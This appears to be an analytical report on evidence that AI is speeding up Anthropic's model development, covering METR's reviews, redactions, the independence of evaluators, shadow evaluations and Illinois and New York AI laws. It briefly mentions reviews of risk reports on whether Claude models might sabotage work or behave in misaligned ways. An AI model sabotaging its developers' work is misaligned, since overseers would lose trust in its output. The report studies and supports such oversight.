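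Investigators can also rule out other causes of faster progress, such as more computing power, hiring, new data or one major breakthrough. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that the last three may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. This kind of argument is weaker if the list of alternatives is incomplete, and the records needed to test them are mostly private.

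Timing gives weaker support for the claim that AI is causing the faster progress. Anthropic says the amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose more steeply in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. The second increase fits the claim, but the company was also growing and training larger models during that time.

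Productivity estimates can at least show whether AI's contribution is large enough to explain a speedup in progress. From the estimated 1.6x gain in researchers' productivity, Todd calculated that overall progress would be about 1.2x faster, which is too little to explain a model that delivered six months of progress in two. Under Redwood Research's formula, AI could account for the 1.88x speedup in Anthropic's November estimate only if it made researchers about 4.6 times as productive. With the lower exponent for labour that matches Anthropic's own estimate, they would need to be about 29 times as productive.

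Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains of about 12x in October, though METR considered those polls very weak evidence. Gains of that size are more than enough to explain the acceleration shown by the index under Redwood Research's assumptions, but far too small under Anthropic's. Unless the index exaggerates the acceleration, either Anthropic was too pessimistic about how productivity affects progress, or something besides AI contributed a good deal.

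Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how better AI improves research, which then produces better AI. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the product of the elasticities around each such loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

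Suppose a 10% improvement in AI makes research 5% more productive, which makes the next models 3% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.6, and their product is 0.3. Further rounds add 0.9%, 0.27% and so on, so the total improvement levels off at about 14%. If the product were 1.1, each round would add more than the last, starting with 11% and then 12.1%.

A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on their own, but are getting stronger. They also allow that AI may improve faster at research benchmarks than at other valuable work. An index made up mainly of easily checked tasks could then overstate both the acceleration and its importance. Their analysis adds a different kind of reasoning, but it doesn't come from a fully separate group of people, since Cunningham works at METR and one of his co-authors is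 partly at Epoch AI.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related result using a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder, and improvements compound when it exceeds 1. According to the model, a laboratory could cross that threshold before its scores showed any acceleration, or progress rapidly without crossing it. The paper proposes measuring, among other things, the length of a development cycle and how much of each improvement carries over to the next model. Laboratories already have much of this information, but slope ratios and doubling times do not include it.

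## Outside reviews that rely on a laboratory's own data

An outside reviewer can find mistakes in a laboratory's reasoning without collecting new data, but it is much harder to find mistakes in the data or notice what the laboratory has left out.

Suppose a reader thinks a laboratory's claim is 70% likely to be right, and a reviewer agrees with the claim. If the reviewer would accept every correct claim and reject half of the wrong ones, the reader's confidence should rise to 82%. But if most errors are in data that the reviewer takes on trust, so that it would reject only a fifth of the wrong claims, confidence should rise only to 74%. Disagreement would be far more informative, because on these assumptions the reviewer disagrees only when the claim is wrong. In 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, and in two of them it disagreed with something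 important that the company had published.

### A conclusion METR accepted for other reasons

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed in May that the risk was very low, but thought the report didn't adequately support this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

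Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. It had found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's poll about Opus 4.6 that month had 16 respondents. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a job, up to 17% of their colleagues could think that it can, at the 95% confidence level.

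METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake hardly changes the result, since 15 unanimous answers would give a limit of 18% instead of the 17% given by 16. But it shows how access helps reviewers, because someone with only Anthropic's summary of the survey could hardly have found it.

Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a gap in its argument that was easier to see from outside. Showing that a model can't replace any researcher doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration, because the model could still make all of them faster.

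METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The evaluations are stronger evidence than the absence of reports, because METR ran them itself, while a laboratory that had automated its research might well not disclose it.

Anthropic's case also relied heavily on private evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other projects. But METR disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it hadn't considered whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of the report. METR recommended bigger and better surveys, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could reveal progress earlier.

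### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next review was much more extensive. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it from speeding up further. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of work for one person.

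Anthropic supplied most of what METR requested. METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and grading answers
- historical data on the efficiency of algorithms and training
- training compute, headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- polls of staff, amounts of code, and spending on AI agents
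- internal analyses and documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also interviewed about fifteen key staff. The two sides had agreed beforehand on a scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Anthropic redacted the detailed list of data from the public version, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the missing items mattered.

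METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis, commented on METR's work and met its staff frequently. METR would have had trouble interpreting the records without such help. But the two researchers probably also influenced Anthropic's estimates, and if they misunderstood something, METR could easily have adopted the same misunderstanding.

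METR didn't test the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them. Three of these models, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. They are the main reason METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7x on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card, and Anthropic supplied all their scores.

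### What METR concluded

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

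This range is so wide because nobody can observe difficulty directly. The harder an analyst assumes the new tasks are relative to the old ones, the larger the gain that a rise in scores on them represents. At 1.1x, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in the past year as it would have made in thirteen months at its old pace, and at 2.9x, as much as in almost three years.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison could understate its progress.

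METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said that a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x wouldn't surprise them. Some members disagreed.

The finding is somewhat more convincing because it surprised METR, and people are less likely to have steered their analysis towards a result they didn't expect. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising in principle because research usually gets harder and progress depends on computing power, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

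METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR called the guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

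In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, so later voters could see the running totals. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress.

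METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident in this assessment, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information. The information that Anthropic withheld might have changed METR's view again.

### Errors METR could catch and errors it inherited

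The evidence looks varied, but all of it came from Anthropic or its staff. METR could correct some kinds of mistake and not others:

| Evidence | Source | Errors METR could catch | Errors METR would inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI scores | Mostly Anthropic's internal benchmarks | Badly chosen trend lines, mistakes in calculation, hidden assumptions | Training that favours the internal tests, or models missing from the data |
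| Training compute and headcount | Company records | Figures that contradict each other | Incomplete or misclassified records |
| Staff polls | Employees' estimates | Vague questions, or productivity mistaken for progress | Enthusiasm that most staff share |
| Interviews | About fifteen members of staff | Accounts that conflict with each other or with records | Beliefs common to everyone interviewed, or facts on excluded topics |
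| Code and spending on agents | Company software | Activity mistaken for useful results | Faults in how the software counts |
| Internal analyses | Anthropic's researchers | Weak arguments and overlooked explanations | Analyses that Anthropic didn't share |

The table is an inference from METR's description of its access, since METR's own detailed account is redacted.

METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown fast enough to explain the acceleration, and this is probably its most reliable finding. Compute is expensive, so a company has good reasons to record it accurately, and the total doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The 80% guess is much less reliable because it depends on how METR interpreted interviews, polls and internal analyses, all of which could reflect the same beliefs among Anthropic's staff.

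Inflated benchmark scores are the most worrying error that outside reviews can inherit from a laboratory's data. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for others. METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less than other companies do, but both could be true if Anthropic focuses heavily on its own tests and little on public ones. In that case, AECI would overstate the acceleration, and comparisons on public tests would understate it.

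METR could have detected some of these problems by inspecting tasks, depending on who chose the tasks. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty grading, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty task. That probability would not apply if Anthropic chose the sample, even in good faith, because staff tend to pick tasks they know work well. The published summary mentions sample tasks but does not explain how they were selected.

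How much a reanalysis can improve on a laboratory's own estimate depends on how much of the error comes from the analysis rather than the data. Suppose the two contribute independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, for a total of 0.42. A reviewer who removed the analysis error would reduce the total to 0.3, the same as averaging the estimate with a second, fully independent study of equal quality. If the data error is instead 0.4 and the analysis error 0.13, the total is still 0.42, but removing the analysis error would reduce it only to 0.4, while the independent study would still reduce it to 0.3.

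The range from 1.1x to 2.9x suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from the analysis, so a review of the analysis was worth doing. METR couldn't remove that part of the uncertainty, because it couldn't tell from the data which assumptions were right. But its review showed how much the result depends on them, which Anthropic's single figure for each model card does not.

METR also thought it could have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently increased again and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Since METR relied on Anthropic's data, an error in those data would probably affect METR's figure and Anthropic's in the same direction, but the 1.9x isn't necessarily too high.

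### Why most of the best evidence is missing

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

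A table in the public version lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. It acknowledged that its assessment doesn't make the evidence transparent, and that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR's freedom to publish its conclusions is an important safeguard, because Anthropic couldn't use redactions to make an alarming result look reassuring. But readers can't assume that the redacted evidence is stronger than what was published. thezvi reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish, but METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same documents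 might have reached a different figure.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions when the report came out. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, although it was still considering the arguments on both sides.

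This is a reasonable defence of redacting training methods, since publishing instructions for acceleration would make AI less safe if acceleration is dangerous. The argument is weaker for information such as the distribution of answers to a poll, which would help readers judge the evidence without telling competitors much. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

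Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described the broader problem a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gave her personal views. She argued that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone depends on opaque judgements. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring many of the dangers. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence so that they can find mistakes and suggest better approaches. An accountant can reasonably certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because other accountants know which rules she applied, but METR had no such rules to apply.

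### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a separate review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR compared the public report with a private version. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

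In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that calling the estimate roughly 2x would have informed readers better than calling it less than 2x. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

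The difference is larger than the wording may suggest. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97x for one leading indicator. If that estimate were proportionally as uncertain as METR's own 1.9x, there would be about a 45% chance that the true figure was at least 2x. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower this chance somewhat. Still, a reader of the public version would probably have thought the chance was small.

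Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess but omitted the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to a threshold. An outsider could catch this selective publication only by seeing both versions, and catching it is perhaps the clearest benefit of METR's access.

But the correction came late. By 5 November, those models were at least sixteen weeks old, and Anthropic had trained newer ones. If the pace of progress really had doubled, those sixteen weeks contained as much progress as about thirty-two weeks at the old pace.

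### Reasons to look fast and reasons to look slow

Anthropic had reasons to welcome a high estimate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever, and investors may pay more for a company whose products improve twice as fast as before. A high estimate also supported chief executive Dario Amodei's September argument for slowing down the whole industry.

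It also had reasons to prefer a low one. A company that reports crossing its own early-warning threshold will probably face closer scrutiny and more pressure to slow down. It may also not want competitors to know how much it has gained from its internal models.

In August, when the threshold was the main issue, Anthropic emphasised that it was below 2x. In November, METR's estimate of about 2x came out shortly before the share offering, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company may have adjusted its message to its audience, or its estimates may have risen because its models were improving quickly. McCandlish says that the work with METR began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating, which makes it less likely that the company arranged the assessment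 just for the offering.

Either motive could have influenced what METR and the public saw, as well as the headline number, because Anthropic decided which requests for data to refuse and which evidence to redact.

### How independent is METR?

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for assessing risks. It discloses on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free tokens. For this assessment, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

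Reviewers may also face pressures other than money. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this, and has since changed its policy so that someone in that position would have to withdraw. None of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A staff member told the magazine that METR considers it extremely important to minimise such pressures.

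Critics in the same article were most frustrated by METR's dependence on Anthropic's cooperation. The company decides who gets access, and no public authority can compel it to share the data, so a reviewer who annoys a laboratory may not be given access again. A sceptic of rapid acceleration complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, also thought the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. The redactions bothered people on both sides because neither could use the hidden evidence to persuade the other.

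METR could also be biased towards alarm. Its donors and staff presumably care about the dangers of advanced AI, and a dramatic finding draws attention to its work. Its record offers some reassurance about both kinds of bias. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and the company's public wording in November, but both times agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low.

Later in November, OpenAI reported only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to the one behind METR's 1.9x, according to Mother Jones, although many employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI's data are separate from Anthropic's, so this is useful evidence against assuming that heavy use of AI doubles the pace of progress everywhere. It doesn't contradict METR, because progress may really have sped up by different amounts at the two companies. OpenAI also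 measured itself and has its own incentives.

The terms of outside reviews vary considerably. METR's first published review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work, and Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Newer agreements provide more access:

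| Review | What reviewers can see | What the laboratory can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, documents and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Require narrowly defined redactions, but not veto findings on risks, incidents and practices |
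| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic under the embedded arrangement. They can publicly question a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it hides. This right would have been useful in November, when METR could disclose that evidence was missing but Anthropic made the final decision on what to remove. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and those with the lowest level of access need its approval to publish.

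OpenAI's agreement has an unusual condition about interviews. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The condition may keep a careless remark from being published as fact, but interviews are most useful when employees disagree with the company or with each other. Under such terms, METR might have needed Anthropic's confirmation before publishing one researcher's view that hiring, rather than AI, was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

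## Reading a dashboard by source

Averaging all the indicators on a dashboard gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most figures. An analyst who knows where each indicator comes from can avoid this by grouping indicators that share a source before combining them. For each group, she asks what single error would shift all of its indicators.

| Source | Indicators that depend on it | An error that would move them all |
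|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | The polls that gave 4x and 12x, and METR's interviews | Employees overrate a tool that their own company makes |
| Anthropic's internal benchmark scores | Anthropic's 1.88x and METR's 1.9x | Training increasingly favours the internal tests |
| Anthropic's code repository | The 80% share, the eightfold growth in code and Kwa's productivity estimate | Code gets longer without becoming more useful |
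| Claude as a rater | The 26% of research work that Claude "leads" | Claude gives AI too much credit |
| OpenAI's agent logs | Task success rates, agent-workdays and daily spending | OpenAI's software counts or labels sessions wrongly |
| METR's tasks | The time horizon, its doubling time and the forecasts that extend it | The tasks are tidier than real research |

The table has fifteen indicators but only six sources, four of them inside Anthropic. The groups also overlap, because Claude reviews code before Anthropic merges it, and a lenient Claude could increase both the amount of merged code and the automation rating. Anthropic also decides what to publish from its four sources, so selective publication could affect all four.

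The errors in the last column need to be specific enough to check. "Staff are biased" is too vague, but Anthropic could test whether its code has become longer by comparing lines per task before and after it introduced agents. If an analyst can't think of an error that would shift every indicator in a group, she has probably grouped indicators that don't belong together.

### Adding one outside indicator

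In the earlier example, the average of five estimates from one laboratory is 1.5x, and the standard deviation of that average is 0.42. Five more estimates from the same laboratory would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.41, because all the estimates share an error of 0.4.

Suppose the analyst instead adds one outside indicator whose error has a standard deviation of 0.6 and is unrelated to the laboratory's. This indicator is less accurate than any of the laboratory's five, whose errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5. To combine it with their average, she weights each by one divided by its variance. The weights are 1/0.178, or 5.6, for the laboratory's average and 1/0.36, or 2.8, for the outside indicator, so the laboratory's average gets two thirds of the total. The combined estimate has a variance of 1/(5.6 + 2.8), or 0.12, and a standard deviation of 0.35.

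If the outside indicator reads 2.1x, the combined estimate rises to 1.7x, and the chance that the true speedup exceeds 2x rises from 12% to about 19%. If it reads 0.9x, the estimate falls to 1.3x and the chance falls to about 2%. Someone who treated all six indicators as independent would put that chance at only about 2% after a 2.1x reading, because the five agreeing estimates would have nearly 90% of the weight.

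The gap between 1.5x and 2.1x is no reason to think that either source is faulty, because given their errors, the two should typically differ by about 0.7. An outside reading of 3.5x would leave a gap that arises by chance less than 1% of the time, so the analyst should then look for a mistake in her assumptions before averaging anything.

### How epidemiologists choose methods

Epidemiologists often can't run the ideal experiment. They can't, for example, randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they use triangulation instead. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define this as integrating results from approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. They ask researchers to state each approach's main biases and, where possible, their expected direction. Ideally, some approaches should overestimate the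 effect and others underestimate it. All of them must address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed.

One example concerns blood pressure and heart disease. Long-term studies followed nearly a million adults, drug trials compared patients who took different treatments, and genetic studies compared people who had inherited higher or lower blood pressure. All three found that lower pressure reduces the risk of heart disease, but the genetic studies found the largest effect and the trials the smallest. The likely biases couldn't explain this order, because they would have exaggerated the results of the trials and the long-term studies, while the genetic results seemed to have little bias. The better explanation was that genes affect blood pressure over a whole life, while a drug trial covers only a few years.

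Different methods can still share a bias. Statins lower cholesterol, and some genetic variants act on the same biological pathway. If that pathway affects the heart in some way other than through cholesterol, a statin trial and a study of those variants could mislead researchers in the same way. A staff survey and an AI rating of Slack messages could also share a bias, because both depend on how employees describe their own work.

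Lawlor and colleagues also say that applying several statistical methods to one dataset isn't triangulation, because errors in the data would affect every result. By that standard, METR's recalculations of Anthropic's index under different assumptions are a useful test of the analysis, but they don't triangulate the speedup.

Surveys and experiments are a promising pair for measuring AI research because they are probably biased in opposite directions. METR thinks that its survey overstated the gain from AI and that its second trial understated it. The survey's median speedup was 3x, while returning developers in the trial saved enough time for a speedup of about 1.2x. If METR is right about both biases, the true figure should lie between these two. But this range is very rough, because the trial's estimate was imprecise and the two studies covered different people in different months. A laboratory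 could get a better range by running both studies on the same researchers in the same month.

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* mostly compares finished studies, but *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches in advance. A dashboard's designers could do the same. If they also wrote down the expected direction of each bias before results arrived, it would be harder to explain away an unwelcome reading.

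### Tests that laboratories don't run

Outside benchmarks are most independent when the tester writes the tasks, keeps them secret, runs the models and decides what to publish. The laboratory then supplies only the model, and can't easily train it for the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's tests of public models now include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

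The main weakness of such tests is delay, since laboratories use models internally before they release them. Outside evaluators can avoid this delay if a laboratory gives them access to its internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on catastrophic risks. Running one set of secret research tasks on all four companies' internal models would need the same kind of access.

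Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a harder test of research ability, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't find the answers online or in their training data, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

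One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given a different kind of data from what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate compute credits and full web access.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents' engineering was much better than their research. They debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

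The agents' judgement was poor. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on weak experiments, and never resumed the search in its remaining 110 hours. It concluded that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper arguing this. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

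No laboratory chose the questions or graded the answers, so the result depends little on the sources behind most of the dashboard. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Both biases would make AI look worse, whereas employees' enthusiasm makes it look better in staff polls. But laboratories had some influence. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

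Two questions are a small sample. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would fail both 25% of the time, and one that could answer only one in twenty would fail both 90% of the time. The two rejections favour the weaker agent by a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, slightly lower than the ratio for a single alarm in the earlier example. The rerun adds less evidence than a new question would have, because something peculiar to the second question could have caused both agents to fail.

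The shadow evaluations also measure whether AI can do a whole project alone, not how much it speeds up people's work. According to Infobae, Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its research mainly by assisting staff. Agents that do excellent engineering but choose bad experiments could still be very helpful to a researcher who chooses good ones. So the rejections are fairly good evidence against near-complete automation in mid-2026, but weak evidence against a 2x speedup.

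Sayash Kapoor, one of two lead authors on the shadow evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that METR's new results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. He had already published a similar finding, so his comment doesn't count as a third opinion. METR's tests and the shadow evaluations did use separate tasks and graders, so their agreement is some evidence for the finding. The most plausible error they share is that both teams may have got less out of the models than a laboratory would, because they tested public models with their own software.

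### Money and other laboratories

Revenue is independent of staff opinions and benchmark graders, but prices, marketing and competitors affect it. Customers also pay for a model months after the research behind it. Sellers of computing power have records of what laboratories buy, which could help check whether faster progress came from larger training runs. But these records don't show how a laboratory divides its chips between research and serving customers.

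Even an indicator this indirect can be worth including. If its error were 1.5, it could barely distinguish a speedup of 1x from one of 3x. But adding it to the laboratory's five estimates would still reduce the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.41, as much as adding five more estimates from the laboratory would.

OpenAI, a second laboratory, has its own staff, records and publisher. In a follow-up to its September article, it estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied a lot by type of work. Agents working autonomously succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

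These figures are about another company, so they are weak evidence of how fast Anthropic is improving, but they help test the methods both companies use. For example, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, while the company's rate of progress rose only slightly. Spending on agents may therefore be a poor guide to speedup at Anthropic too.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll, even though OpenAI asked several months later. The difference may be real, or it may come from the question, since thinking about losing colleagues could produce a more careful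 answer than choosing a multiple. Asking both questions at both companies would show which explanation is right.

For now, such comparisons are hard to make. Naam bases his criticism of benchmark forecasts on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed about how its agents perform in real work.

### Evaluators and staff inside the laboratory

Embedded evaluators work inside a laboratory for longer than a single review takes. This could let them choose their own samples, watch how staff produce a figure, and notice when the company stops tracking a measure that has become inconvenient. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argues that reviewers with more access understand the situation better and are more able to point out problems. He calls METR's November assessment, which was separate from the embedded programme, a good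 illustration of why evaluators are useful.

Evaluators may gradually adopt the laboratory's assumptions, because they hear the same conversations as the staff and depend on the staff for explanations. Rotating the evaluators would help, and so would having them write down their own estimate before seeing the company's. It also helps that METR works at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI, because a fault in one evaluator's methods won't affect the findings at both companies.

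Employees can reveal things that no indicator shows, such as a private estimate much higher than the published one. Staff who come forward belong to the same group that answers the polls, but they report on documents and decisions instead of guessing their own productivity. If no one comes forward, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since speaking out can end a career. Illinois will prohibit developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations of its new AI safety law, and will require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But a doubling of research speed isn't in itself a violation, so an employee who reports it may not be protected.

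### What the law lets officials obtain

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use of their models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Officials also receive assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The state agency and the attorney general get the audit report, and the public gets a summary and a redacted version, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

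None of these duties requires an estimate of research speedup, and none gives officials routine access to agent logs, staff surveys or the scores of unreleased models. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance", which means checking whether the company follows the rules. Such an audit could still be useful for tracking research speed, but only if the company has made specific promises about it. If its framework says that it will measure the pace of progress and act when the pace doubles, the auditor could check whether it did.

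New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must tell the department who they are, how to contact them and, if privately held, who owns them. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The office also receives assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that these assessments and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and anything else it considers relevant to safety.

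Unlike Illinois law, the RAISE Act doesn't require an annual audit, and the reports it does require are about danger, not speed. The office can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, so it may be able to ask for more detailed assessments. It is unclear whether it could demand a measure of automation from a company that sees no catastrophic risk.

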